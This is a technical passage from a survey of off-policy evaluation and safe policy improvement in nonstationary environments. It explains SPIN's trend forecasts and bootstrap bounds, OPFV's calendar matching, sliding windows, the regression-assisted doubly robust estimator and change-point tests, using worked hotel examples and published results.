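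Both environments changed in regular cycles, which suits a method that forecasts with sine and cosine curves. The diabetes simulator was a somewhat harder test, because glucose responds nonlinearly to insulin and performance need not follow any simple curve. Neither environment changed abruptly, as might happen with a new competitor or an illness, and Chandak and colleagues say that their method may not be safe after such a change. None of the change depended on the actions taken, and the simulator supplied exact probabilities for the logged actions, which real logs often lack.

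More recent work supports the general warning in a different setting. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained eight algorithms designed to respect safety limits on a single simulated diabetes patient per group, then tested them on new patients. The new patients' bodies responded differently to insulin and food, so the transitions had changed. Seven of the eight algorithms lost between 8 and 13 percentage points of time in the healthy glucose range. One fell from 89% to 78%, below the 80% it was supposed to maintain. The eighth gained two points, but it had reached only 37% on its training patient.

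These algorithms learn by interacting with a simulator and don't run a high-confidence test on logged data, so their losses are not failures of the 95% guarantee. Kwon and colleagues also studied a single switch from one patient to another, not slow changes in one patient's body.

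## Can a policy's future performance be forecast from past logs?

In the ten-week example, a straight line fitted to the weekly figures correctly forecast 0.40 for the declining candidate in week 11. A real hotel would not have those figures, because the candidate never ran. It would have to use importance weighting, which would give noisy estimates. A safe forecasting method therefore needs a way to fit a trend to noisy estimates, a measure of the forecast's uncertainty, and a reason to believe that the trend will continue.

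### Evaluation as a time series

Importance weighting gives one estimate of a policy's return for each logged episode, and the standard method averages these estimates. In *Predictive Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Nonstationary Decision Problems*, Thomas, Theocharous and colleagues (2017) instead put the estimates in date order and predict the next one. They use ARIMA, a standard family of models that predict a series from its own recent values and recent forecast errors.

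Their main example was three years of data from an Adobe customer's website. They counted orders per visit, since a click that leads to no sale earns nothing. They evaluated the same policy that had produced the log, so every importance weight was one and the weighting could not have caused the changes. Orders per visit still differed between the first 500 days and the next 500 (p < 0.005). The rate rose over time, so a forecast based on the past average would have been too low.

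Theocharous and colleagues describe this work again in their 2020 overview, using data from a large hotel and entertainment company. They estimated the click rate of a new policy for choosing promotions from about 300,000 episodes covering several days. The estimate started at about 10%, fell almost to zero near the middle of the data, and then returned close to its starting level. The difference between the first 100,000 episodes and the next 60,000 was far too large to be due to chance (p = 1.6 × 10⁻³³).

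Both papers scored the two methods by going through each log in order, predicting the next value from everything before it, and comparing the prediction with the estimate that followed. The table gives the typical size of the errors, measured as root mean squared error. The units differ between rows.

| Data | Average of the past | Time-series forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated car whose acceleration declines | 68.2 | 17.2 |
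| Marketing data with strong change (2017) | 0.0068 | 0.0033 |
| Marketing data with mild change (2017) | 0.00029 | 0.00025 |
| Marketing data with little change (2017) | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| Hotel and entertainment company (2020 overview) | 0.036 | 0.025 |

Forecasting helped most where the environment changed most, and it did no harm where little changed. The overview also found no harm for a bank's website, where the two methods had equal errors.

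The hotel company's figures probably understate the benefit. Nobody knows the policy's true click rate in any hour, so the forecasts were scored against noisy estimates of it. The noise adds roughly the same amount to both squared errors, so it nearly cancels in their difference, $0.036^2-0.025^2$, which is about 0.00067. Without that noise, the average's error must therefore have been at least the square root of this, about 2.6 percentage points, for a policy whose click rate never rose much above 10%.

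However, an average of the entire past is easy to beat when the rate collapses and recovers within days. An average of the last few hours would also have followed that swing. The forecasts covered only one short step ahead, whereas a company choosing a policy may care about the next month. They also had no confidence intervals, so they could not support a safety test. Theocharous and colleagues call high-confidence forecasting infeasible in complete generality and suggest looking for special structure that would make it possible.

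### Searching for the policy with the best forecast

The 2017 method evaluates a policy that has already been chosen. *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020) introduced Prognosticator, which searches for the policy with the highest forecast performance. For any policy, it estimates how much reward the policy would have produced in each past episode, fits a curve to these estimates by regression, and extends the curve into the future. It then adjusts the policy step by step to raise the forecast.

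A regression forecast is a weighted sum of the past estimates. These are the weights for a straight line fitted to ten weeks and extended to week 11:

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | −0.20 | −0.13 | −0.07 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

A plain average would give every week a weight of 0.10. The line gives the first three weeks negative weights, so a policy's forecast goes up if it would have done worse in those weeks. This makes sense if the trend is real, because a policy that did badly at first and well later is improving.

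It can also easily mislead the search. Suppose a policy would have earned 0.20 in weeks 1 to 3 and 0.50 in every week since. Its forecast for week 11 is $1.4\times0.50-0.4\times0.20=0.62$, although it would never have earned more than 0.50 in any earlier week. If the early figures were low only because of noise, that noise raises the forecast and makes the search favor the policy.

On three simulated problems, Prognosticator handled change better than two methods that keep adapting a policy as new data arrive. But it has no safety test, and Chandak and colleagues write that using it on safety-critical problems would be irresponsible. Their method, SPIN, adds such a test.

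Another approach is to forecast the environment and then find a good policy for it. *Tempo Adaptation in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) assumes that a measurable quantity fully describes how the environment has changed, and that a noisy reading of it arrives after each episode. The method predicts the next value of this quantity from the last few readings and computes a near-optimal policy for the predicted environment. A clinic might use a patient's insulin sensitivity as the quantity, but a hotel would struggle to find one measurement that captures everything about its guests' changing tastes. SPIN avoids this problem by forecasting only each policy's performance, which is a single number per episode.

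### How SPIN works

Like the 2015 procedure, SPIN splits the data into training and test sets, but it uses forecasts of future performance in both stages. It first selects the policy with the highest lower confidence bound on its forecast as the candidate, then tests that candidate in five steps.

1. **Estimate past performance.** For each logged episode $i$, SPIN uses importance weighting to estimate what the candidate would have earned. It does the same for the baseline.
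2. **Fit a trend.** It regresses these estimates on chosen functions of time, $\phi(i)$. These might be a constant and the week number, or sine and cosine curves for seasonal patterns.
3. **Extrapolate.** It evaluates the fitted trend $m$ episodes after the last logged episode, $k$. If the new policy will run for several episodes before the next update, SPIN uses its average forecast over those episodes.
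4. **Find the uncertainty.** It computes a confidence interval around each forecast with a method called the wild bootstrap.
5. **Compare.** It deploys the candidate only if the lower bound on the candidate's forecast is higher than the upper bound on the baseline's.

With $Y$ for the list of past estimates and $\Phi$ for the table of time functions, one row per episode, steps 2 and 3 amount to

$$\hat\rho_{k+m}=\phi(k+m)\,(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^\top Y$$

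This is ordinary least squares. If $\phi$ contains only a constant, the forecast is the average of the past performance estimates, so the stationary method is a special case of SPIN.

Step 5 needs two bounds because the baseline's future performance is also unknown. Each bound may fail with probability $\delta/2$, or 2.5% when the total permitted error is 5%, so the chance that at least one fails is at most $\delta$. If both hold, a candidate that passes is better than the baseline.

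#### The wild bootstrap

A confidence interval describes how much a forecast would vary if the same history were repeated with different random outcomes. The log contains only one history, so SPIN has to generate artificial ones that resemble it.

SPIN first records the residuals, which are the gaps between the past estimates and the fitted trend. It then reverses the sign of each residual with probability 1/2, so a week that was 0.05 above the trend may now be 0.05 below it. SPIN adds the new residuals back to the trend to get a simulated history, fits a new trend to that history, and makes a new forecast. It repeats this process many times. With ten weekly figures, there are $2^{10}=1{,}024$ possible combinations of signs.

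Under the straight-line weights above, changing the sign of a residual of 0.05 in week 10 lowers that week's figure by 0.10 and the forecast by $0.4\times0.10=0.04$. The same change in week 4 doesn't affect the forecast, because week 4 has a weight of zero.

SPIN does not read the interval directly from the spread of these forecasts. For each imitation, it computes how far the new forecast is from the original one and divides by an estimated standard error:

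$$t^*=\frac{\hat\rho^*_{k+m}-\hat\rho_{k+m}}{\hat s^*}$$

The standard error for the original data, $\hat s$, comes from multiplying each week's residual by its weight, squaring the products, summing them, and taking the square root. The lower bound is the original forecast minus $\hat s$ times the 97.5th percentile of the $t^*$ values. The upper bound uses the 2.5th percentile instead.

Reversing the signs of residuals suits importance-weighted data because each week's residuals keep their size. Some weeks are much noisier than others, for example because the hotel was running a different policy then and the weights were larger. Shuffling residuals between weeks, a common alternative, is valid only if every week is equally noisy. A standard t-interval also requires this. Another alternative, resampling blocks of consecutive weeks, requires a stationary process.

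SPIN finds its candidate policy by maximizing the lower bound that this procedure produces. To do this, Chandak and colleagues calculate how a small change in the policy would affect every step, including the sorting that produces the percentiles. They also reward policies that keep some randomness in their actions, because the deployed policy generates the next log, and a policy that almost always takes the same action leaves little data for evaluating others.

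### SPIN on the ten-week example

Given enough data, the stationary test gives the wrong result for both candidates from the ten-week example. The baseline will earn 0.50 in week 11. The test accepts the falling candidate for deployment, though it will earn only 0.40 that week, and rejects the rising one, which will earn 0.60.

Suppose SPIN fits a straight line, treating each visit as a separate observation. As before, the candidate's weighted outcomes have a standard deviation of 1 per visit. The baseline produced the log, so its outcomes need no weighting, and their standard deviation is 0.5. The table shows typical results.

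| Candidate | Visits per week | Forecast | Lower bound | Baseline's upper bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 100 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.57 | Keep baseline |
| Falling | 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.52 | Keep baseline |
| Rising | 100 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.57 | Keep baseline |
| Rising | 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 | Deploy |

With 1,000 visits a week, SPIN makes the right decision about both candidates. With 100, it is still safe but misses the improvement. The rising candidate needs about 400 visits a week to have a 50% chance of passing.

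The test needs this much data partly because it uses two separate bounds. If the errors in the two forecasts are independent, a candidate exactly as good as the baseline has about a 0.4% chance of passing, far below the permitted 5%. A single 95% bound on the difference between the forecasts would need only about 160 visits a week for the rising candidate, and fewer if random variation in the log shifted both forecasts in the same direction.

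The rest of the loss of precision comes from forecasting itself. An average weights all ten weeks equally, while a forecast from a fitted line gives large weights to the last few weeks and negative weights to the first few, which increases the noise. The next table shows how much data each type of trend needs to match the precision of a plain average.

| Trend fitted to ten weeks | Forecast for week 11 | Forecast for week 14 |
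|---|---|---|
| Horizontal line (the average) | 1 | 1 |
| Straight line | 4.7 times as much | 9.8 times as much |
| Parabola | 14 times as much | 87 times as much |

Unlike a straight line, a parabola can follow a decline that is leveling off. But it needs about three times as much data to forecast one week ahead, and about nine times as much for four weeks. A user who wants to assume less about the trend therefore needs a much larger log, or must accept that SPIN will usually keep the baseline. For the same reason, SPIN improved less than the stationary method in the simulations where nothing changed.

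### What the guarantee depends on

SPIN's central assumption is that every policy's performance follows the chosen functions of time, apart from random noise:

$$\rho(\pi,M_i)=\phi(i)\,w+\xi_i$$

Here $M_i$ is the environment in episode $i$, $w$ is a list of coefficients that can differ between policies, and $\xi_i$ is noise with mean zero. The noise may be larger in some episodes than in others, but it has to be independent across episodes.

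Independence can easily fail. If a television program about the hotel's town raises bookings for three weeks, the residuals for those weeks will all be positive for the same reason. The wild bootstrap randomizes the sign of each residual separately, as if the three were unrelated, so the resulting interval will usually be too narrow. Chandak and colleagues suggest that future versions use ARIMA models, which can represent noise that persists.

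The importance weights require the exact probabilities with which past policies chose their actions. If the hotel has to estimate these probabilities from the log, the estimates of past performance may be biased, and the error rate may rise.

Even when all this holds, the coverage guarantee is only asymptotic. Chandak and colleagues prove that the interval's probability of containing the true future performance approaches the intended level as the number of logged episodes grows. Their theorem is for sine and cosine functions, so it does not directly cover the straight line in the hotel example. For a log of $n$ episodes, the coverage error of a standard t-interval shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. For bootstrap methods, it shrinks at least that fast, and at best in proportion to $1/n^{1.5}$. The constants in these rates are unknown, so a hotel can't use them to calculate how far its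 own interval's coverage is from 95%.

SPIN also reuses its test data. In principle, each safety test needs data that no earlier test has used, because earlier results influence which policy runs next and so which candidates come up later. But discarding the test data after each update would leave very little for the next one, so SPIN keeps adding to the same test set. Chandak and colleagues accept the resulting dependence because the extra data make the intervals narrower. In their simulations, any error from this dependence was small compared with the error from assuming stationarity.

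#### The reviewers' objections

NeurIPS reviewers also directed most of their criticism at the assumption about trends. They gave the paper by Chandak and colleagues scores of 9, 7, 6 and 6. One reviewer had no intuition for what a smooth trend in performance implies about changes in rewards and transitions, and asked whether the assumption was connected to the more familiar limit on how much the rules can change per episode.

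They replied that they saw no direct connection. Under a limit on the size of each change, performance in week 10 restricts what can happen in week 11, and weeks 1 to 9 add no further information. Under SPIN's assumption, the earlier weeks help because they reveal the slope. This is a fair answer, but the assumption is restrictive. SPIN can make useful forecasts because it rules out any future that departs from the pattern in the log, even if each weekly change is small.

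A second objection was that the functions of time seemed to be fixed in advance. They confirmed this but noted that the functions can be nonlinear and that a sine and cosine basis can follow many kinds of trend. They also cited the diabetes results as evidence that SPIN can tolerate an imperfect fit.

Another reviewer doubted that many real problems have smooth trends. SPIN's developers recommended checking the fit with standard statistical tests before using the method, and argued that a rough trend is still better than the horizontal line that stationary methods assume. They also cited the 2017 marketing data as a case where the assumption looks reasonable. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the 2017 forecasts came from ARIMA, which adapts to recent values, while SPIN's regression needs one pattern that holds across the whole log and continues afterwards. A test of fit can reject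 a trend that doesn't match the past, but it can't confirm that a trend will continue.

The same reviewer asked how much data SPIN needs and what happens if the imitation histories are poor. The authors replied that there is no exact answer and referred to the rates given above.

The first reviewer asked for evidence of what each part of the method contributes, so the researchers ran the comparison without the safety test on separate data, which produced the high failure rates reported earlier. They also chose candidates by the forecast itself instead of its lower bound. This changed the error rate by at most half a percentage point, so the safety test matters far more than how the candidate is chosen.

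### Can regression forecasts handle abrupt change?

The literature appears to disagree about whether this kind of regression can handle abrupt change. Shimizu and colleagues divide earlier work into methods for smooth change and methods for abrupt change, and put Prognosticator with the methods for abrupt change. SPIN uses the same kind of regression, but Chandak and colleagues exclude "abrupt breaks or jumps" from its guarantee.

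The two papers use "abrupt" in different senses. Shimizu and colleagues divide the log into periods and assume the environment may change only between them. Performance then changes in steps, and they call this pattern abrupt. Prognosticator and SPIN also treat the environment as constant within each episode, but their regression can forecast the next episode's performance only if performance follows a smooth curve across episodes. *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs* lists sudden jumps among the cases that Prognosticator does not cover. Prognosticator and SPIN therefore allow many small steps along a trend, but they do not handle a large break in it.

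A large break can lead the safety test to approve a policy it should reject. Suppose the candidate earns 0.70 in weeks 1 to 9, then drops to 0.40 in week 10 because a competitor has opened, and stays there. A straight-line fit gives week 10 a weight of 0.4, so the forecast for week 11 is $0.6\times0.70+0.4\times0.40=0.58$. With 1,000 visits a week, the candidate's lower bound is about 0.54 and the baseline's upper bound is 0.52. SPIN would therefore deploy the candidate, which now earns 0.40, even though the log contains a full week of data from after the drop.

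If the drop comes in week 6 instead, the same method forecasts 0.30, which is too low, because it fits a steep decline to a single step. The hotel keeps the baseline, which is the right decision, but it does so because of a mistaken forecast. If there were an equally large rise in week 6, the forecast would be too high by the same amount.

In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments*, Chandak, Shankar and colleagues later replaced the assumption of a smooth trend with the assumption that the environment may change from episode to episode, but the way it changes stays fixed. This also allows for changes that a policy's own actions cause, such as wear on a machine. Because the method relies on that regularity, it can't handle a kind of change that has never occurred before.

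### Matching dates on the calendar

One of the SPIN reviewers asked whether adding something to the state would solve the whole problem. The obvious addition is the date. A changing environment can then be treated as a stationary one in which the date is a feature of each visit, like the type of traveler. Shimizu and colleagues explain that this is not enough on its own, because the correction for a context shift divides each context's new share by its old share, and next month's dates have an old share of zero.

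Their method, OPFV (2025), gets around this by using features of the date that do recur. Next Saturday is not in the log, but earlier Saturdays are. The user chooses a calendar feature $c(t)$, such as the day of the week, the season or whether the date is a holiday. OPFV then gives extra weight to records that share this feature with the target date $t'$. For policies that don't themselves depend on the date, the estimate is

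$$\hat\rho_{t'}(\pi_c)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left\{\frac{\mathbb 1[c(t_i)=c(t')]}{p(c(t'))}\,\frac{\pi_c(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_b(a_i\mid s_i)}\big(r_i-\hat f(s_i,t_i,a_i)\big)+\sum_a\pi_c(a\mid s_i)\,\hat f(s_i,t',a)\right\}$$

The first fraction is new, and the second is the usual importance weight. The first fraction's numerator is 1 if record $i$ shares the calendar feature and 0 otherwise, and its denominator is the share of the log that has the feature. If visits are spread evenly over the week, this fraction is 7 for a Saturday record and 0 for every other record.

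The function $\hat f$ is a model fitted to the log that predicts the reward from the situation, the date and the action. OPFV uses it to predict the candidate's reward on the target date, and uses the matching records to correct the model's errors. If $\hat f$ is zero everywhere, the formula is the importance-weighted average over past Saturdays.

#### When the calendar is enough

The bias of the estimate depends on how different the matching dates really are from the target date. Let $q(s,t,a)$ be the true expected reward at time $t$, and let $\Delta_q=q(s,t,a)-q(s,t',a)$ be the difference between a logged date and the target date. Let $\Delta_{\hat f}$ be the same difference according to the model. Shimizu and colleagues show that

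$$\text{bias}=\mathbb E\left[\frac{\mathbb 1[c(t)=c(t')]}{p(c(t'))}\,\big(\Delta_q-\Delta_{\hat f}\big)\right]$$

The bias is zero if past Saturdays have the same expected rewards as next Saturday, or if the model correctly predicts the difference between them, even if it mispredicts the rewards themselves.

Suppose the hotel's candidate policy would have earned 0.70, 0.67, 0.64 and 0.61 on the last four Saturdays and will earn 0.58 on the next. Without a model, OPFV averages the four past values and estimates 0.655, which is 0.075 too high. Using only Saturdays accounts for the difference between Saturdays and weekdays, but averaging them ignores the decline from week to week.

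A model can remove some of the remaining bias. The simulations by Shimizu and colleagues used a random forest, which predicts by averaging logged outcomes from similar records. It can learn that recent Saturdays were worse than earlier ones, but it cannot project the decline past the end of the log. At best it would predict 0.61 for next Saturday, which leaves a bias of 0.03. Calendar matching accounts for recurring changes but not trends, so a hotel that faces both would need a model that can extrapolate.

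The bias formula has no term for a change in the mix of visitors, so the hotel would have to correct for this context shift separately.

A more detailed calendar feature, such as "Saturday in August", lowers the bias because the matching dates are more alike, but raises the variance because fewer records match. The feature also has to occur in the log, so one month of data can reveal weekly patterns but not seasonal ones. Shimizu and colleagues choose the feature automatically by minimizing an estimate of squared bias plus variance. They estimate each feature's bias by comparing its result with that of the most detailed feature available. This comparison can detect differences between calendar groups, but not a decline that affects every group equally, because the most detailed feature also relies on old records.

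Shimizu and colleagues tested OPFV on simulated data with eight seasons a year, using one year's log to predict the next. Half of the expected reward came from the seasonal pattern and half from the individual date. OPFV followed the seasonal changes in the policy's value, whereas Prognosticator made large errors in some seasons. The researchers attribute these errors to Prognosticator's regression, which has to predict future values from the period number alone, and to noisy estimates when each period contains few records. When they reduced the seasonal share of the reward to a fifth or less, OPFV was no more accurate than the other methods. The simulation favors OPFV in one respect, because the simulated seasons repeat on schedule the following year.

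### A test on video recommendations

Shimizu and colleagues also tested OPFV on KuaiRec, a set of real logs from the Chinese video app Kuaishou. The reward is the time a user spent watching a video divided by the video's length, so watching it twice gives a reward of 2. To save computing time, they used a random 100 of the 3,327 videos. They trained each method's policy on records from July 5 to August 4, 2020, and evaluated it on the following month. They repeated this ten times with different random seeds.

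| Method | Mean value | Standard deviation over 10 runs |
|---|---|---|
| OPFV, calendar feature chosen automatically | 1.67 | 0.63 |
| OPFV, day of the week | 1.60 | 0.56 |
| Regression model of rewards | 1.48 | 0.31 |
| Prognosticator | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Importance weighting with a reward model | 1.15 | 0.57 |
| Importance weighting | 1.02 | 0.70 |

OPFV has the highest mean, but the results overlap heavily. The better version of OPFV leads the regression model by 0.19, but if the runs are independent, that difference has a standard error of about 0.22, so it could easily be chance. The lead over Prognosticator, 0.28, is about one standard error, and only the lead over plain importance weighting, 0.65, is more than two. Shimizu and colleagues describe OPFV's values as much higher than those of existing methods, which is too strong for the comparisons with regression and Prognosticator.

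The values in the table are estimates, because none of the learned policies ran on the app. Shimizu and colleagues averaged three off-policy estimators to estimate each policy's value in the second month, and they report that each estimator alone gave similar conclusions. The standard deviations measure only variation between random seeds, so they don't indicate how the methods would compare in a different month. The first month contains only four or five of each weekday, so the test could not show whether OPFV handles seasons or holidays in practice.

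For safe policy improvement, the spread of policy values matters as much as the mean. OPFV's standard deviation is twice that of the regression model. If the values were normally distributed, about 14% of the policies from the better version of OPFV would fall below 1.0, compared with about 6% for the regression model. A company whose current policy earned 1.0 might therefore prefer the regression model, even though its average is lower.

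OPFV has no safety test to catch the bad runs. It looks for the policy with the highest estimated future value without checking it against a baseline on separate data. Shimizu and colleagues say it would be straightforward to add a preference for policies with less uncertain estimates. One could also use OPFV's estimates in a test like SPIN's, comparing a lower bound for the candidate with an upper bound for the baseline. Those bounds would account for random error in the estimates, but not for the bias that remains when next Saturday differs from past Saturdays in a way the model did not predict.

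## How much of the old data can still be used?

Forecasting and calendar matching only work if the change follows a pattern. A hotel that doesn't want to assume a pattern can instead ask which of its old records still describe its visitors. Recent records are the most relevant but few, so an estimate based on them alone is noisy. Older records are plentiful, but visitors' tastes may have changed since.

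### Sliding windows and exponential decay

A simple compromise is to average only the last few weeks. *When People Change their Mind* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2019) introduced this idea to off-policy evaluation as a sliding window. The table applies it to the declining candidate from the ten-week example, which will earn 0.40 in week 11. Each week has 100 visits, and a single weighted outcome has a standard deviation of 1.

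| Weeks averaged | Typical estimate | Bias | Standard error | Typical total error | How often a 95% interval contains 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.100 | 0.104 | 94% |
| 2 | 0.445 | 0.045 | 0.071 | 0.084 | 90% |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.058 | 0.083 | 82% |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.045 | 0.101 | 48% |
| 10 | 0.565 | 0.165 | 0.032 | 0.168 | Under 0.1% |

Three weeks gives the smallest total error here, but the best length depends on how much data there is. It would be six weeks with 10 visits a week and one week with 1,000. It also depends on how fast the environment changes, which the hotel usually doesn't know.

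Jagerman and colleagues assume that a policy's performance changes by at most $k$ from one time step to the next. Averaging over a whole log of $t$ steps can then bias the estimate of current performance by up to $k(t-1)/2$. Averaging over only the last $\tau$ steps lowers this limit to $k(\tau-1)/2$, but the variance is proportional to $1/\tau$, so a shorter window increases it.

Exponential decay keeps every record but gives older ones less weight:

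$$\hat\rho_t(\pi_c)=\frac{1-\alpha}{1-\alpha^t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\alpha^{t-i}\,\frac{\pi_c(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_b(a_i\mid s_i)}\,r_i$$

With $\alpha=0.5$ and one step per week, the latest week gets about half the weight, the week before it a quarter, and so on. In a long log, the bias is at most $k\alpha/(1-\alpha)$, and the variance is $(1-\alpha)/(1+\alpha)$ times that of a single step. If $\alpha$ is chosen to give the same variance as a window of $\tau$ steps, the bias bound is also the same, $k(\tau-1)/2$. For example, decay with $\alpha=0.5$ has the same variance and bias bound as a three-week window. The choice between the two methods therefore matters much less than the choice of $\tau$ or $\alpha$.

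On data from the music site Last.fm and the bookmarking site Delicious, Jagerman and colleagues found that both methods tracked gradual and abrupt changes in a policy's performance much better than ordinary importance weighting did. However, both methods estimate present performance, and Shimizu and colleagues note that they become heavily biased when the target is far in the future. If the candidate's decline continued to week 14, the three-week average would be 0.15 too high.

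#### Why the confidence intervals fail

As the last column of the table shows, a longer window gives a narrower interval around a more biased estimate, just as averaging the whole log does. This is a more serious problem for a safety test.

Tuning the window for accuracy doesn't solve this. Suppose the bias grows in proportion to the window's length and the variance shrinks in inverse proportion. The mean squared error is then smallest when the squared bias is half the variance, which makes the bias about 0.71 standard errors. A nominal 95% interval then contains the true value only 89% of the time. A larger log doesn't help, because the most accurate window becomes shorter and the ratio of bias to standard error stays the same. Coverage is even lower for the three-week window in the table, at 82%, because its target is a week past the end of the log.

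A safety test may still give the right answer by luck. With three weeks of data, the typical estimate for the declining candidate is 0.46, so the test almost always rejects it against a baseline of 0.50. But the candidate actually earns 0.40, and against a baseline that earns 0.41, the same test would wrongly deploy it 22% of the time.

### Using old rewards only for prediction

A window causes bias because it treats old rewards as current. Liu, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Asymptotically Unbiased Off-Policy Policy Evaluation when Reusing Old Data in Nonstationary Environments*, instead use old rewards only to make a prediction, which they then correct with a small current sample. They borrow this approach from survey statistics, where a researcher might combine last year's full survey with a few new interviews.

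Their method, the regression-assisted doubly robust estimator, has three steps.

1. Fit a model $\hat r(s,a)$ to old data. It predicts the reward for each action in each situation.
2. Use the current sample to adjust the model's predictions with a straight line, $g(s,a)=\hat\beta_1+\hat\beta_2\,\hat r(s,a)$.
3. Calculate what the candidate would earn if $g$ were correct, then add the average weighted error of $g$ in the current sample.

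With $n$ current records, the estimate is

$$\hat\rho(\pi_c)=\sum_{s,a}P(s)\,\pi_c(a\mid s)\,g(s,a)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi_c(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_b(a_i\mid s_i)}\big(r_i-g(s_i,a_i)\big)$$

If the mix of situations $P(s)$ is unknown, one can average over the situations in the current sample. If the mix hasn't changed, one can also include situations from the old records, because this step doesn't use their rewards.

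#### Why old data add so little bias

In the version without the adjustment, $g$ is the old model. Suppose this model predicts that the candidate earns 0.58, its average over weeks 1 to 9, but the candidate now earns 0.43. The weighted errors in the current sample will average −0.15, apart from random noise, and adding this to 0.58 gives 0.43. The correction works however wrong the old model is, so this version is unbiased.

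A bad model makes the estimate noisier because the noise depends on the size of the prediction errors. If a good model halves the standard deviation of the weighted outcomes, 100 current visits give the same precision as 400 would without the model.

The adjustment in step 2 helps when the old model is systematically wrong. Suppose a price rise halves the click rate of every offer. The old predictions are now double the true rates, but they still show which offers suit which visitors. Setting $\hat\beta_2$ to 0.5 makes them accurate again. If the old predictions have become useless, $\hat\beta_2$ will be close to zero, and the estimate will rely almost entirely on current data.

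The adjusted version has a small bias because it uses the current sample both to fit the line and to make the correction. This bias shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, while the random error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. Going from 100 to 10,000 visits would cut the bias a hundredfold and the random error tenfold. Liu and colleagues prove that the coverage of the usual interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, approaches 95% as the current sample grows.

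This also suggests that, for safe policy improvement, the hotel could use old data to choose the candidate policy and build the reward model, and save the current sample for the safety test.

#### What the experiments found

In 2023, Liu and colleagues tested the method on two recommendation problems. For the first, they made the rewards rise and fall over time in a labeled YouTube dataset with 31,703 contexts and 47 actions. For the second, they divided real MovieLens film ratings into 60-day periods and evaluated a policy that recommends one of 19 genres to each of 1,923 users.

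The new method produced the narrowest intervals among the methods that achieved the intended 95% coverage, which included importance weighting on current data alone. Sliding windows had poor coverage, and on MovieLens this was true even when the window added only one earlier period. The new method also had a much lower error than importance weighting on current data, even when it learned its predictions from a single earlier period. Unlike sliding windows, it was not sensitive to how many old periods it used.

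These coverage results come from the larger of two sample sizes, where the number of current records equaled the number of users or contexts. A simulated task with ten decisions per episode was a harder test because each period supplied only ten episodes. The lower confidence bound, which is required for a safety test, was still valid in that task.

Liu and colleagues also fed each method's estimates into a regression forecast like Prognosticator's. Some sliding windows gave accurate estimates for the present but poor forecasts. The researchers suggest that a fitted trend can average out random noise but not bias. Their own method gave the best forecasts except on MovieLens with the smaller sample.

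To use the estimator, a hotel needs some current data from a policy that gives every relevant action a nonzero probability, and it needs to know when the environment changed. The hotel may not meet these requirements. Liu and colleagues assume that the log divides into periods with known boundaries and that rewards change only between periods. If tastes changed halfway through the "current" sample, the correction would mix old and new rewards, and the bias would return.

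### Finding the latest stable stretch

When the boundaries are unknown, one can look for them in the log. Li, Shi and colleagues (2022) developed a test for this in *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning*. It checks whether the optimal value function $Q(s,a)$, the expected discounted return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, stays constant over time. If it does, so does the best policy.

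The test considers many possible change points $u$ between the start of the log, $T_0$, and its end, $T$. For each one, it estimates $Q$ separately from the data before and after $u$, and measures how much the two estimates differ. One version of the test statistic is

$$\max_u\ \sqrt{\frac{(u-T_0)(T-u)}{(T-T_0)^2}}\ \times\ \operatorname*{average}_{(s,a)}\left|\hat Q_{\text{before}}(s,a)-\hat Q_{\text{after}}(s,a)\right|$$

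This is a CUSUM (cumulative sum) statistic, a standard tool for finding change points. The square root gives less weight to points near either end of the log, where one of the two estimates relies on little data. It equals 0.5 in the middle and 0.3 a tenth of the way from either end. The test ignores points within a chosen distance of either end.

The two estimates would differ by chance even if nothing had changed. The test uses a multiplier bootstrap to find out by how much. It multiplies each record's prediction error by a random number from a standard normal distribution and calculates the statistic that these random errors would produce. Li and colleagues repeated this 2,000 times in their simulations. The p-value is the share of bootstrap statistics that exceed the real one.

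To find the latest stable stretch, the method tests a short period at the end of the log, then progressively longer ones, until it detects a change. An ordinary learning algorithm then uses only the longest period that passed the test, or the whole log if no change was detected.

In simulations with an abrupt or gradual change halfway through, the test kept the false alarm rate near the intended 5%, but gradual changes were harder to detect. In another simulation, modeled on a health study, the test gave too many false alarms when the tested period started exactly at the change, because people's states had not yet settled into their new pattern. Its estimates of the change point clustered around step 30, but the true change was at step 25. Estimating the change too late discards a little usable data but keeps outdated data out.

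#### What a constant value function leaves out

The test is designed to ignore changes in the logging policy and in the mix of states, because neither affects the best action in a given state. But a change in the mix of states can reverse the ranking of two fixed policies, as it did when business travelers replaced leisure travelers at the hotel.

Changed transitions can also make a fixed policy perform worse without changing the optimal value function. Suppose an offer starts sending more guests to a different booking page. Under the best policy, this page is just as valuable as the old one, but the baseline handles it badly. The baseline then earns less, even though $Q$ has not changed. The test helps a company decide which data to learn a new policy from, but it doesn't show that the baseline's performance is stable.

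### The 2018 Intern Health Study

Li and colleagues applied their method to a trial with first-year doctors in the United States. Each week for 26 weeks, each doctor had a 1/4 chance of being sent phone messages encouraging physical activity. Wristbands counted their steps. Messages like these can lose their effect or become a burden, so the researchers had reason to expect the doctors' responses to change over time.

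They learned a policy for each medical specialty from the first 22 weeks and used the last four weeks to estimate how many steps a day each policy would produce. The table compares policies learned from the latest stable stretch with those learned from all 22 weeks, using a discount factor of 0.9.

| Specialty | Doctors | Latest stable stretch | All 22 weeks | Random messages, as in the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
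| Emergency medicine | 141 | 8,237 | 8,108 | 7,824 |
| Pediatrics | 211 | 7,883 | 7,925 | 7,731 |
| Family practice | 125 | 8,063 | 8,063 | 7,968 |

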